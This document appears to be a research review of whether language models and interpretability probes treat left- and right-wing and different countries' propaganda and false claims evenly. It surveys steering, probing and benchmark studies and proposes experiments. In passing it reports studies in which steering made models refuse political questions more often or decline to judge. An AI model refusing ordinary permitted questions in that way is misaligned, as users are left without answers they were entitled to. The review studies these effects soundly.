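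Positive scores on the partisan direction are supposed to mean Republican and negative scores Democratic. Nearly all of the aligned model's 84 scores were positive, and they averaged 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets. Yet Tam judged all the resulting texts balanced.

To explain the offset, Tam used the autoencoder to split the average score into parts. A term that is the same for every text contributed 0.114, the active features 0.041 and the reconstruction error 0.013. Most of the active features' contribution came from one feature for formal, structured writing with numbered points and cited sources. Of 20 tweets that strongly activated it, 18 were Republican, so the probe had apparently learned to treat a formal style as slightly Republican.

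Tam attributes the constant, 0.114, to the average position of congressional tweets on the partisan direction, but the published figures don't fit this explanation. If Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, the average of all tweets must lie between those numbers. Tam may have shifted the tweet scores before reporting them, or the constant may not equal the tweets' average, since the features also contribute to every reconstruction.

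The probe's zero point depends on the tweets used to train it, and changing a text's format can move its score to the other side of zero. A moderation team that treated every positive score as Republican would misclassify neutral text. Comparing two posts with the same format largely avoids the problem.

### More than one left and right

Using a single direction to represent politics assumes that political views vary along one line. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in eight open models. The researchers separated four contrasts between left-leaning and right-leaning positions: economic equality versus the market, international cooperation versus the nation, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. GPT-4o wrote statements for both sides of each contrast, based on 970 news headlines,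 and the researchers extracted directions from the models' activations.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Hu and colleagues compared the direction for economic equality, which they count as left, with the direction for authority, which they count as right. The similarity was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that early layers do not distinguish some left-wing concepts from right-wing ones, but later layers do.

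The 0.85 may be less meaningful than it looks. The method behind it ignores the labels and finds the direction along which the paired statements differ most. The researchers' plots also show left and right statements almost overlapping in early layers. The direction at layer 8 might therefore reflect how GPT-4o phrases opposing statements. The researchers' test on new texts is better evidence for separating the four contrasts. Probes trained on separate contrasts stayed accurate on statements from other sources, while a probe trained on a single left–right label became less accurate.

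In this scheme, the immigrant post falls under the contrast between nation and world, and the post about taxing billionaires falls under the economic one. So removing a single averaged partisan direction could leave much of the political difference between the posts in place. An experiment would have to remove a direction for each contrast, or use pairs of posts that take opposite sides on the same issue.

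Hu and colleagues also asked a Llama 3 model whether raising taxes on the rich to help the poor would have a positive or negative social impact. When they steered the model to the right, "negative" became the leading candidate for the next word in the middle layers. In the last two layers, a word piece that could begin "subjective" replaced it, which would lead the model to decline to judge. Someone who read only the answer might conclude that steering had done nothing.

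Steering a model towards a political side can also affect whether it answers. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, steered Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B towards conservative answers on 126 political questions. Gemma gave more conservative answers and almost never refused. Llama sometimes refused instead, on average 5.5 to 10.5 per cent of the time, depending on the method and whether the question came with an argument.

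Kabir and colleagues attribute the difference to the richness of the models' political representations. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many SAE features in Gemma as in Llama, and ablating 71 of Gemma's political features made it refuse more often on most topics. This causal evidence is suggestive at best because, as they acknowledge, the ablation may have damaged other abilities. Ablating 71 unrelated features would help to test whether such damage explains the refusals. The ratio of 7.3 also includes every feature that a political statement activates, political or not, and two separately trained dictionaries can split the same information into different numbers of features.

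In a test of political asymmetry, the refusals matter more than the explanation. If a model declines to judge 10 per cent of one side's posts and none of the other's, leaving out those posts could hide or create an asymmetry.

### Steering a judgement of slant

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing whether political side affects judgement. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements, one in the name of each of 40 members of Congress on each of six issues, such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Zhang then steered three models with partisan directions found by Kim and colleagues' method, and asked them whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative.

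The steering strength ran from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative) in seven steps. Zhang also varied the number of attention heads steered, from 8 to 96, starting with those that best predicted politicians' scores.

With 32 heads steered, Llama 2 labelled most statements conservative when pushed left and the great majority of the same statements liberal when pushed right. Zhang compares this to confirmation bias in people, because the model seems to judge a text relative to its own position, so that moving the model left makes it place texts further right.

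For each model and number of heads, Zhang calculated the correlation between steering strength and the average label:

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Zhang takes a negative correlation to mean that pushing the model left makes it call more statements conservative, as happens in Llama 2. This conflicts with the paper's stated scoring of +2 for a liberal label and −2 for a conservative one, under which Llama 2's move from conservative labels at −30 to liberal labels at 30 would produce a positive correlation. Zhang's later thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), gives the same scoring and table, so it doesn't settle the matter. But both works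 include a diagram of Llama 2's labels that shows the direction of the change without relying on the scoring. Zhang probably used the opposite scoring in the calculation, in which case the reading of the table is correct.

On that reading, Llama 3.1 usually did the reverse, calling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests that this model treats its own ideology and the bias it perceives in a text as the same thing. Steering left may simply have made "liberal" a more likely answer, whatever the statement. Neither explanation accounts for why the sign is positive with 8, 16, 64 and 96 heads but negative with 32.

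Each correlation is based on only seven averages, so it would have to be above about 0.75 or below about −0.75 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Llama 3.1's correlations (0.43 and −0.55) and Qwen's (−0.67 and 0.35) all fall short. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, since they would be close to 1 or −1 even if each step changed the label of just one statement.

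The strongest steering may also have disrupted the models' general functioning. Zhang left strengths of −30 and 30 out of a separate test of voting choices because they often made the text incoherent, but included them in the slant test.

The same directions had much less effect on the voting choices. When told to answer as a liberal, all three models overwhelmingly chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump, no matter how strongly they were pushed. When Llama 2 was told to answer as a conservative, pushing it right made it more likely to choose Biden. Zhang also asked Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. Pushing it left moved its rewrites as a whole to the left, and in one of them it added phrases such as "systemic oppression".

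There is good evidence that a partisan direction can change Llama 2's judgement of slant, but the evidence for Qwen is weaker and the result for Llama 3.1 is unstable. These results don't show whether it would also change a judgement of propaganda, which is different from slant. "Taxes on the rich should go up" is plainly left-leaning but not manipulative, and a model's judgement of a post's slant could change without changing its judgement of whether the post uses a scare tactic.

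### How much a small overlap could matter

A propaganda probe can treat the two sides differently even if it doesn't closely resemble a partisan probe. The cosine between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are the same. No one appears to have published the cosine between a propaganda direction and the partisan direction, but suppose it is 0.2, with the overlap on the Republican side. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, like Llama 3.1 8B, two randomly chosen directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.2 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

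Now take harmless posts from both sides. Suppose that their average activations differ only along the partisan direction, by Tam's 1.94 standard deviations, and that posts vary equally in every direction. The gap between the sides' average propaganda scores is then

0.2 × 1.94 ≈ 0.39 standard deviations

Put the left's average at −0.194 and the right's at 0.194, and assume that scores on each side follow a normal curve. A threshold of 1.645 would flag 5 per cent of harmless posts from a group averaging 0. The right's average is closer to this threshold, so the detector flags about 7.3 per cent of the right's harmless posts and 3.3 per cent of the left's. Other overlaps give these rates:

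| Cosine | Gap in standard deviations | Harmless right-wing posts flagged | Harmless left-wing posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 10.4% | 2.1% |

A modest difference in average scores can therefore make one side's false-positive rate more than double the other's. The overlap also affects how much real propaganda the detector catches. If propaganda raises a post's score by 2.5 standard deviations on both sides, a detector with a cosine of 0.2 catches 85 per cent of propaganda from the right and 75 per cent from the left.

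These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any real detector would perform. Tam's results show that at least one of the assumptions is false. If posts varied equally in every direction, the mean difference between Republican and Democratic tweets would separate them about as well as the trained probe. But the mean difference had an AUC of only 0.715, against 0.945 for the probe. Tam takes this to mean that partisanship occupies several dimensions. Tweets may also vary widely along the mean difference for reasons unrelated to party, and the trained probe may learn to discount that variation.

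With unequal variation, the cosine with the partisan probe no longer determines the gap. What matters is how far apart the two sides' averages are along the propaganda direction, divided by the spread of posts along it:

gap = *u*·(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / σ

where *u* is the propaganda direction, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two sides' average activations, and σ is the standard deviation of scores within a side. An AUC of 0.715 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8. If the propaganda direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the mean difference, and posts vary equally along both, the gap is only 0.16 standard deviations and the false-positive rates are about 5.9 and 4.2 per cent.

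The value of 1.94 is also probably too high for ordinary posts, because it comes from professional politicians' tweets, which differ in subject as well as side. Matched pairs would remove some of that difference. But the sides may also differ in tone or format, which could widen the gap or cancel it.

Assuming normal curves is another simplification. Two normal curves 1.94 standard deviations apart would give an AUC of about 0.915, not 0.945. False-positive rates depend on the tails of the distributions, where a departure from the normal curve can matter most, so researchers should count flagged posts directly.

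### The direct experiment

To settle the question, an experiment would have to measure a model's internal representation of propaganda on matched pairs of left- and right-wing texts, then test whether political side causes any gap. It could use the base and aligned versions of an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B.

The texts should cover many issues and take opposite sides on each, for example a post for higher immigration and one against it. Each side needs a calm version and one that uses a scare tactic. Raters from both parties who don't know the experiment's purpose should check that the two scare posts are equally manipulative and accurate.

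Researchers should also check that the posts match in emotional tone. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered Mistral 7B with directions for emotions while it answered a German voter questionnaire. Positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones to the right, though its ranking of the parties hardly changed. If fear and right-wing positions are linked inside a model, a frightening post could appear more right-wing than a hopeful one that takes the same position.

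Researchers would need about 100 pairs of calm posts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, if scores vary independently. An overlap with the partisan direction should produce a gap between the calm posts. To find out whether the tactic itself raises one side's score more, researchers would compare how much scores rise from calm posts to scare posts on each side. Detecting a gap of the same size in that comparison would take about 200 sets of four posts. Both numbers would be lower if the posts were closely matched, and higher if many of the pairs were near-identical and covered only a few issues.

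The researchers would then train the propaganda probe on other texts, with as many left-wing as right-wing examples in both the propaganda class and the harmless class. They should test the probe on issues left out of training and report results for both the mean difference and the corrected direction. They would learn the partisan directions only from calm posts, to keep attack rhetoric out of those directions, and would not reuse these posts in the final test. If they took the partisan direction from the mean difference of the test pairs, removing that direction would eliminate the average gap by arithmetic alone.

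To test whether the partisan directions have a causal effect, researchers should next ablate (remove) them at one layer, then read the propaganda probe at a later layer and record the model's final verdict. Removing them at the probe's own layer would show only how much they overlap with the probe's direction, since the new scores can be calculated without running the rest of the model. Researchers should set each post's partisan score to the average for the test posts, not to zero, since zero may be unusual for those texts. If a newly trained probe can still tell left from right afterwards, they should remove further directions.

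Repeating the procedure with random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Posts often vary little along random directions, so researchers should also remove unrelated directions along which the posts vary as much as they do along the partisan ones. After each ablation, they need to check that the model still recognises scare tactics in non-political texts, such as advertisements for burglar alarms, because the gap would also disappear if the model could no longer recognise any scare tactic. They should also report refusals separately and repeat the test while varying how the person asking introduces themselves.

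The combination of results would indicate where an asymmetry comes from:

| Gap in probe scores | Gap in verdicts | After removing the partisan directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both gaps shrink | Political side affects the judgement |
| Yes | Yes | Only the probe gap shrinks | The probe overlaps with politics, but the verdict gap has another source |
| Yes | No | The probe gap shrinks | The representation is uneven, but the verdicts are not |
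| No | Yes | The verdict gap stays | An added rule, or a representation that the probe missed |

As a further check, researchers could repeat Zhang's experiment with the question "Does this post use manipulative tactics?", steering the model left and right in small steps no larger than the natural difference between the two sides' posts. If political side affects the judgement, the model's verdicts on the two scare posts should move in opposite directions. If both move the same way, steering has probably changed how readily the model answers yes, and testing the calm posts would help to confirm this.

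## Whether models judge propaganda and falsehood evenly between left and right

No one appears to have published how often language models wrongly label harmless posts from the left and the right as propaganda. A platform would want to know this before using a model to flag posts. Researchers have measured how well models detect propaganda techniques, which persuasive messages they endorse, whether they correct false claims about parties, and how a party's name changes their reading of a text. These tests record only the models' answers, so an uneven result could come from a politically uneven internal concept, an added rule, or something else.

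### How well models detect propaganda techniques

Jose and Greenstadt asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find six techniques in news articles, including name-calling and appeals to fear. GPT-4 did best, but its F1 was 0.16 out of 1, against 0.67 for a version of RoBERTa trained on the task. The comparison probably overstates RoBERTa's advantage, because its figures seem to come from a contest in which systems received the passages that annotators had marked and only had to name the technique. The chatbots had to find the passages too. An earlier trained system that also had to find them scored 0.14.

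Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave models an easier task. Each model read a whole article and listed which of 14 techniques appeared anywhere in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 63.6 out of 100, about the same as a smaller model trained on the task (63.2). Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, but they also listed many more techniques that the annotators had not marked. The table shows how many techniques the models listed for every 100 that annotators marked, calculated from the published precision and recall.

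| Model | Listed and marked by annotators | Listed but not marked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33 | 23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to explain each choice | 95 | 163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 | 67 |

Some of the extra flags may be correct, since annotators of this corpus often missed techniques. Jose and Greenstadt raise the same possibility about their models' many false positives. But if most of the extra flags are wrong, these models are flagging a lot of harmless text, and a political skew could affect whose text they flag.

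Neither study breaks its results down by political side. Both use versions of the same corpus. Its propaganda comes mostly from right-wing outlets, so the corpus has too little left-wing propaganda for a fair comparison.

Specially trained detectors can score much higher. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) report an F1 of 0.98 for a model that classifies whole articles as propaganda or not. They combined that corpus with the outlet-labelled collection used for Proppy, and had three experts check a sample of the second collection by hand. But 350 of their 485 propaganda articles came from the first collection and 346 of their 359 harmless articles came from the second, so the detector could have done fairly well by telling the collections apart. It must have learned more than that, because it also agreed closely with three annotators on 200 articles written by Llama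 3.1. They did not test whether the detector treats left-wing and right-wing articles equally.

### Which persuasive messages models endorse

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) prompted six small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to act as a typical social media user and rate how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). They then repeated the test with the models acting as a left-leaning user and as a right-leaning user.

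The texts were 7,730 tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear, and the other half was not marked as using any propaganda technique. The table gives the average ratings estimated by the paper's statistical model.

| User the model plays | Tweets, no technique | Tweets, technique | News, no technique | News, technique |
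|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

When the models took the role of a typical or left-leaning user, they rated tweets that used a propaganda technique 0.8 to 0.9 points lower than tweets that didn't. In the role of a right-leaning user, they rated both kinds equally. Name-calling and slogans generally lowered the typical and left-leaning ratings of tweets most, while appeals to fear and loaded language raised the right-leaning ratings most. In the news passages, slogans raised the right-leaning ratings most.

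Antelmi and colleagues did not sort the texts by political side, so the right-leaning user may have agreed with more of them. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models expect right-wing people to like propaganda. Automatic labels for the tweets' topics include "Ukrainian Nazis", "Donbass Genocide" and "NATO Threat", which are common themes in Russian messaging about the war. Jose and colleagues also note that the English news collection is the corpus discussed above, so many of its passages come from conservative sites. A passage with a slogan may make a site's politics clearer than a neutral sentence from the same article does.

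A fairer test would give the models both the immigrant post and the billionaire post. If the left-leaning user endorsed the billionaire post as readily as the right-leaning user endorsed the immigrant post, the models would be treating the two sides' propaganda alike.

The exact ratings also depend on how the question is asked. When Antelmi and colleagues reworded it and reversed the scale, the ratings of individual tweets changed by an average of 1.05 points, although the main patterns stayed broadly the same. A low rating also doesn't mean a model has recognised a technique, since the rating may just reflect disagreement with the message.

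### False claims about German parties

Few tests of falsehood compare parties directly. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) does, using 38 policy claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that shows voters where parties stand. It includes questions that assume a false version of a party's position. One asks whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD does not favour permanent border controls. The AfD does favour them, so a good answer corrects the premise.

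They asked three models 882 such questions, three times each, and had annotators read the answers. The table shows how often each model rejected the false premise.

| Party in the question | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 26.0% | 19.7% | 8.7% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 24.1% | 12.5% |

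GPT-4o corrected false claims about the AfD far more often than false claims about any other party, but it treated the two centre parties almost identically. Llama, by contrast, corrected false claims about Die Linke most often, and Mistral rarely corrected false claims about any party.

GPT-4o may also have been more accurate about the AfD's positions. To measure this, the researchers asked it about each position directly and collected six answers. When all six were right, GPT-4o rejected the false premise in all three attempts for 56.9 per cent of questions about the AfD, about 52 per cent for Die Linke, 50 per cent for the SPD and 46 per cent for the CDU/CSU. Judging by the percentages, only 144 of these questions were about the AfD and 108 about Die Linke, so the difference between those two parties could easily be due to chance.

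The same percentages imply that GPT-4o got all six direct answers right for 69 per cent of the questions about the AfD but only 49 per cent of those about Die Linke. It rejected the premise in all three attempts for 44 per cent of AfD questions and 27 per cent of Die Linke questions. If it had known Die Linke's positions as well as the AfD's, and rejected premises at the same rate for each level of knowledge, the Die Linke figure would have been about 37 per cent. Better knowledge of the AfD's positions therefore accounts for more than half of the gap in rejection rates.

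GPT-4o also sometimes rejected false premises about the AfD when its direct answers were little better than guesses. It did so in all three attempts for 25 per cent of those questions, and for none of the equivalent questions about Die Linke or the SPD. But that is only six questions out of 24, probably based on about four policy claims.

GPT-4o corrected claims about both the AfD and Die Linke more often than claims about the centre parties. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that it may be copying the way people talk, since people often challenge claims about controversial parties. They leave open whether this explains the result better than a specific tendency to oppose the AfD.

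The false claims were about the parties and did not come from them, so correcting one about the AfD is not a judgement against the party. It may even help the AfD with voters who want border controls. The researchers also collected answers to questions with true premises but did not analyse those answers, so a model that disputed everything said about the AfD, true or false, would have done very well on this test.

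### PolitiFact's verdicts and the sources that models cite

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims by politicians and others that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. They asked the models to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

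Without web search, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.38. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did only slightly better than others. Search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76 but did not help the Gemini models. When GPT-4o with search also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, its score rose to 0.92. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the 0.92 mainly shows that the model could find and use the right article.

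The task is hard because there are six ratings, and a model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" is counted as wrong. Even with the summaries, GPT-4o with search correctly rated only 64 per cent of the "Pants on Fire" claims. Low scores therefore don't mean that the models usually confused truth with falsehood.

DeVerna and colleagues told the models who had made each claim, but they did not report errors by the speaker's party. Comparing the models' overall accuracy for each party could mislead. The published figures imply that Llama 3.2 3B rated about 70 per cent of all claims "Mostly false", and a model that did this regardless of party would make more mistakes about the party with more true claims in the sample. It would be better to compare the share of each party's true claims that a model rated false. Repeating the test without the speakers' names would show whether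 the names affected the ratings.

Even a careful comparison by party depends on which claims are in the sample. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a test in which people rated the truthfulness of political statements. On average, they gave Republican and Democratic statements similar ratings. They overrated statements by the centre-left Australian Labor Party more than those by the centre-right Liberal Party, but their own politics had no detectable effect. One possible explanation is that the Labor statements in the sample happened to sound more believable.

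The sources that models cite lean left. DeVerna and colleagues scored websites from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for sites that only Republicans shared. Among the sources cited by two OpenAI search models, the most common score was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score. The lean remained after the researchers removed PolitiFact. Most of the cited sites had high reliability ratings.

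This scale measures who shares a site, and a site's articles may be more or less partisan than its audience. Reliable sites may also have more Democratic audiences, as the Twitter studies of news sharing suggest. In that case, a model that always chose the most reliable source would still appear to lean left. DeVerna and colleagues mention both this explanation and a bias in the model or its search system. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether a model prefers left-leaning sites over equally reliable right-leaning ones that support the same conclusion.

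A left-leaning source can also lead to a verdict that favours the right, as when PolitiFact confirms a Republican's claim. The lean in citations is therefore weak evidence of a lean in verdicts.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers on X

People already use chatbots to check posts. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

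*Fact-check?* (2026) reports that the people who asked Grok were more often Republicans and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 posts. On these posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often (57.9 per cent of the time) as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 per cent).

That doesn't show whether Grok was equally accurate about both sides. It could have been too harsh on one party's posts and too lenient on the other's while agreeing with fact-checkers equally often for both. The sample is also too small to rule out a substantial gap in agreement. If half of the 188 posts came from each side, the gap would have to be about 20 percentage points for a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

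Republicans and Democrats could receive different verdicts on the same post if chatbots adjust their verdicts to the person asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found they do with political opinions. Researchers could check this by submitting identical posts through accounts with different political histories.

### Ratings of news outlets

Models can also judge whole outlets, which matters when a search system chooses sources. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the models could rate most of the outlets. Rotaru and colleagues reported early evidence in 2024 that models favour left-leaning outlets, but they used a small number of sources.

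Outlets may differ in quality, so a higher average rating for left-leaning ones does not by itself show bias. Suppose a model gives left-leaning outlets an average of 8 out of 10 and right-leaning ones 5, while experts give them 7.5 and 5.5. The model's gap is 3 points and the experts' is 2, so only the extra point needs explaining. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, using expert ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

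This method has two weaknesses. Experts may have a political lean, and a model may be repeating expert ratings from its training data. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt) addresses the first by also comparing three models' ratings of 47 outlets with those of people from different political camps. If a model's ratings are closer to one camp's than the experts' ratings are, that is better evidence of a lean than disagreement with experts alone.

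A model that rates outlets unevenly may still judge posts evenly when nothing in them identifies the source. If a post includes a link, the outlet's name could affect the model's judgment.

### The same text with a different party's name

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) avoided differences in quality by changing only the party's name in each text. It used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Each statement appeared once without a party's name and once with the name of each of four parties, as in "We Greens stand for...". Two GPT models and two Llama models labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

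Naming the left-wing Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made "positive" 15.9 points less likely and "negative" 17.2 points more likely. Naming the centre-right People's Party had a smaller effect in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, ten human coders responded to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to those of the two centre parties.

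These figures are averages, and a party's name matters more when a text is ambiguous. Without a name, the models would call a typical statement neutral about three-quarters of the time. Adding the Greens' name made them about 46 percentage points more likely to call it positive, compared with 22 points for the human coders.

"Negative" here means opposed to immigration, so the label does not mean that the Freedom Party's statements are bad. The models' guesses were also reasonable, because in this task the party's name is evidence of what a statement means, though Vallejo Vera and Driggers call the effect a bias. The Freedom Party probably means something different by "a modern and objective immigration policy" than the Greens do.

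The same habit would be harder to defend in propaganda detection. The immigrant post uses a scare tactic no matter who wrote it, so a party's name should not change whether a model finds one. But a model that has learned to associate the Freedom Party with scare tactics may find them in ambiguous posts that carry the party's name, and it could do the same to a left-wing party it associates with them.

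### How far the results point to a lean

These findings don't establish a general bias against the right. GPT-4o's answers about the AfD and the OpenAI models' citations are the clearest evidence of one, but better knowledge explains much of the first and differences in reliability could explain the second. The smaller models in the German study did not single out the AfD. In the Austrian study, party names changed the models' readings in both directions, most strongly for the parties furthest from the centre.

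The German and Austrian studies are the best controlled. In the German study, every premise was false, so the parties could not differ in how often the claims about them were true. In the Austrian study, the text was the same for every party. Neither study tested whether models judge a text to be manipulative, but researchers could do so simply by combining the two methods. They could take calm posts and scare posts, attribute each one to a Republican, a Democrat or no one, and ask a model whether it uses manipulative tactics. If the model flagged the calm posts more often under one party's name than the other's, the posts' content could not explain the difference in false positives.

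Researchers would need about 1,060 calm posts for each party to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a false-positive rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent, if they used different posts for each party. They could probably use fewer if they tested each post twice, once with each party's name. Swapping names would not show whether the model treats left-wing and right-wing content equally, so they would also need matched pairs of left-wing and right-wing posts without names.

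The experiment would be especially useful on current models. The newest models in the studies above date from 2025, and no one appears to have published similar comparisons for models released in late 2026. Newer models are probably more accurate, but their remaining errors could still fall unequally on left and right.

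## Whether models recognise propaganda equally across countries

A model could treat Republicans and Democrats evenly and still treat countries unevenly. Suppose one post reads "If we don't stop Beijing now, your children will grow up taking its orders", and another is identical except that it names Washington. The scare tactic is the same, but Americans of either party might find the first post more reasonable. A test that only balances left and right wouldn't detect the same tendency in a model.

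No one appears to have published a comparison of how well models recognise rival states' propaganda when the texts are equally manipulative. Researchers have mostly measured which country's narratives models repeat, prefer or avoid.

### How one country's framing becomes the baseline

A model learns from its training text what ordinary reporting sounds like. If most of that text describes Chinese naval patrols near Taiwan as "aggression" and American ones as "freedom of navigation", the model will treat both phrases as plain description, and a post that reverses them will stand out. A probe can learn the same standard if its harmless examples are mostly American news reports and its propaganda examples are mostly Russian and Chinese.

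Some evidence suggests that state media in the training text can shift a model's views. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes an experiment by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training collections. Further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. This doesn't show that the models became worse at recognising Chinese propaganda. But Feng and colleagues' detectors missed more falsehoods from the political side whose text they had been trained on, so a model trained on one country's state media could similarly miss more of that country's propaganda.

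### DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They took 1,200 news stories from a Taiwanese platform that tracks online trolls and used a model to turn each one into an open-ended question without names, dates or places, such as what happens to a society when companies downsize. Both DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high answered every question in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English, for a total of 7,200 answers.

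GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese state propaganda, including official narratives, slogans and the handling of dissent. A score of 1 on any of them was enough to label the answer propaganda. A separate score measured negative framing of the United States.

| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
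|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

For propaganda, the language mattered more than the model. The American model's propaganda rate in Simplified Chinese was twice the Chinese model's rate in Traditional Chinese. This fits the idea that models learn their baseline from text, since much Simplified Chinese text comes from the mainland. In Traditional Chinese, the two models' counts were 29 and 19 answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

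The main weakness is the judge, GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as o3-mini-high and was only about 80 per cent accurate in a pilot. If it mislabelled a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 answers in Simplified Chinese, it made 240 errors. It flagged only 82 answers as propaganda, so at least 158 of those errors would be propaganda that it missed. The pilot may have contained harder cases, but the true rates could be well above the published ones.

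One human annotator also checked a sample of 60 propaganda labels for each model and agreed with 93 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 97 per cent for o3-mini-high. The published precision and recall fit a sample with 15 flagged answers per model, not the 30 that the paper reports. If there were 15, the annotator rejected three of the flags for DeepSeek-R1 and two for o3-mini-high.

The rubric covers Chinese narratives and criticism of the United States, but not American narratives or criticism of China, and a more accurate judge would not fix this. If each model praised its own country in 5 per cent of its answers, only the Chinese model's praise would count. The zeros for o3-mini-high therefore show that GPT-4o found no anti-American answers, but they don't measure how many answers were pro-American.

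*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) compares models' agreement with pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian framings of the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty matched statements about the war in 112 languages. The study measures agreement rather than recognition of propaganda, but the same statements could test recognition if the models were asked a different question.

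### Rival accounts of the same event

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked four models to judge competing accounts of 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War. Each event had a neutral description and two accounts from the viewpoints of different countries (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union or China). The models had to choose one account, call both wrong or call both equally correct.

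The table shows the results for the 14 events involving the United States and China. The accounts first had no country labels, then correct labels, and finally swapped labels.

| Model | Chose American account, no labels | Chose Chinese account, no labels | Both wrong, correct labels | Both wrong, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 76.2% |
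| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 0% | 66.7% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |

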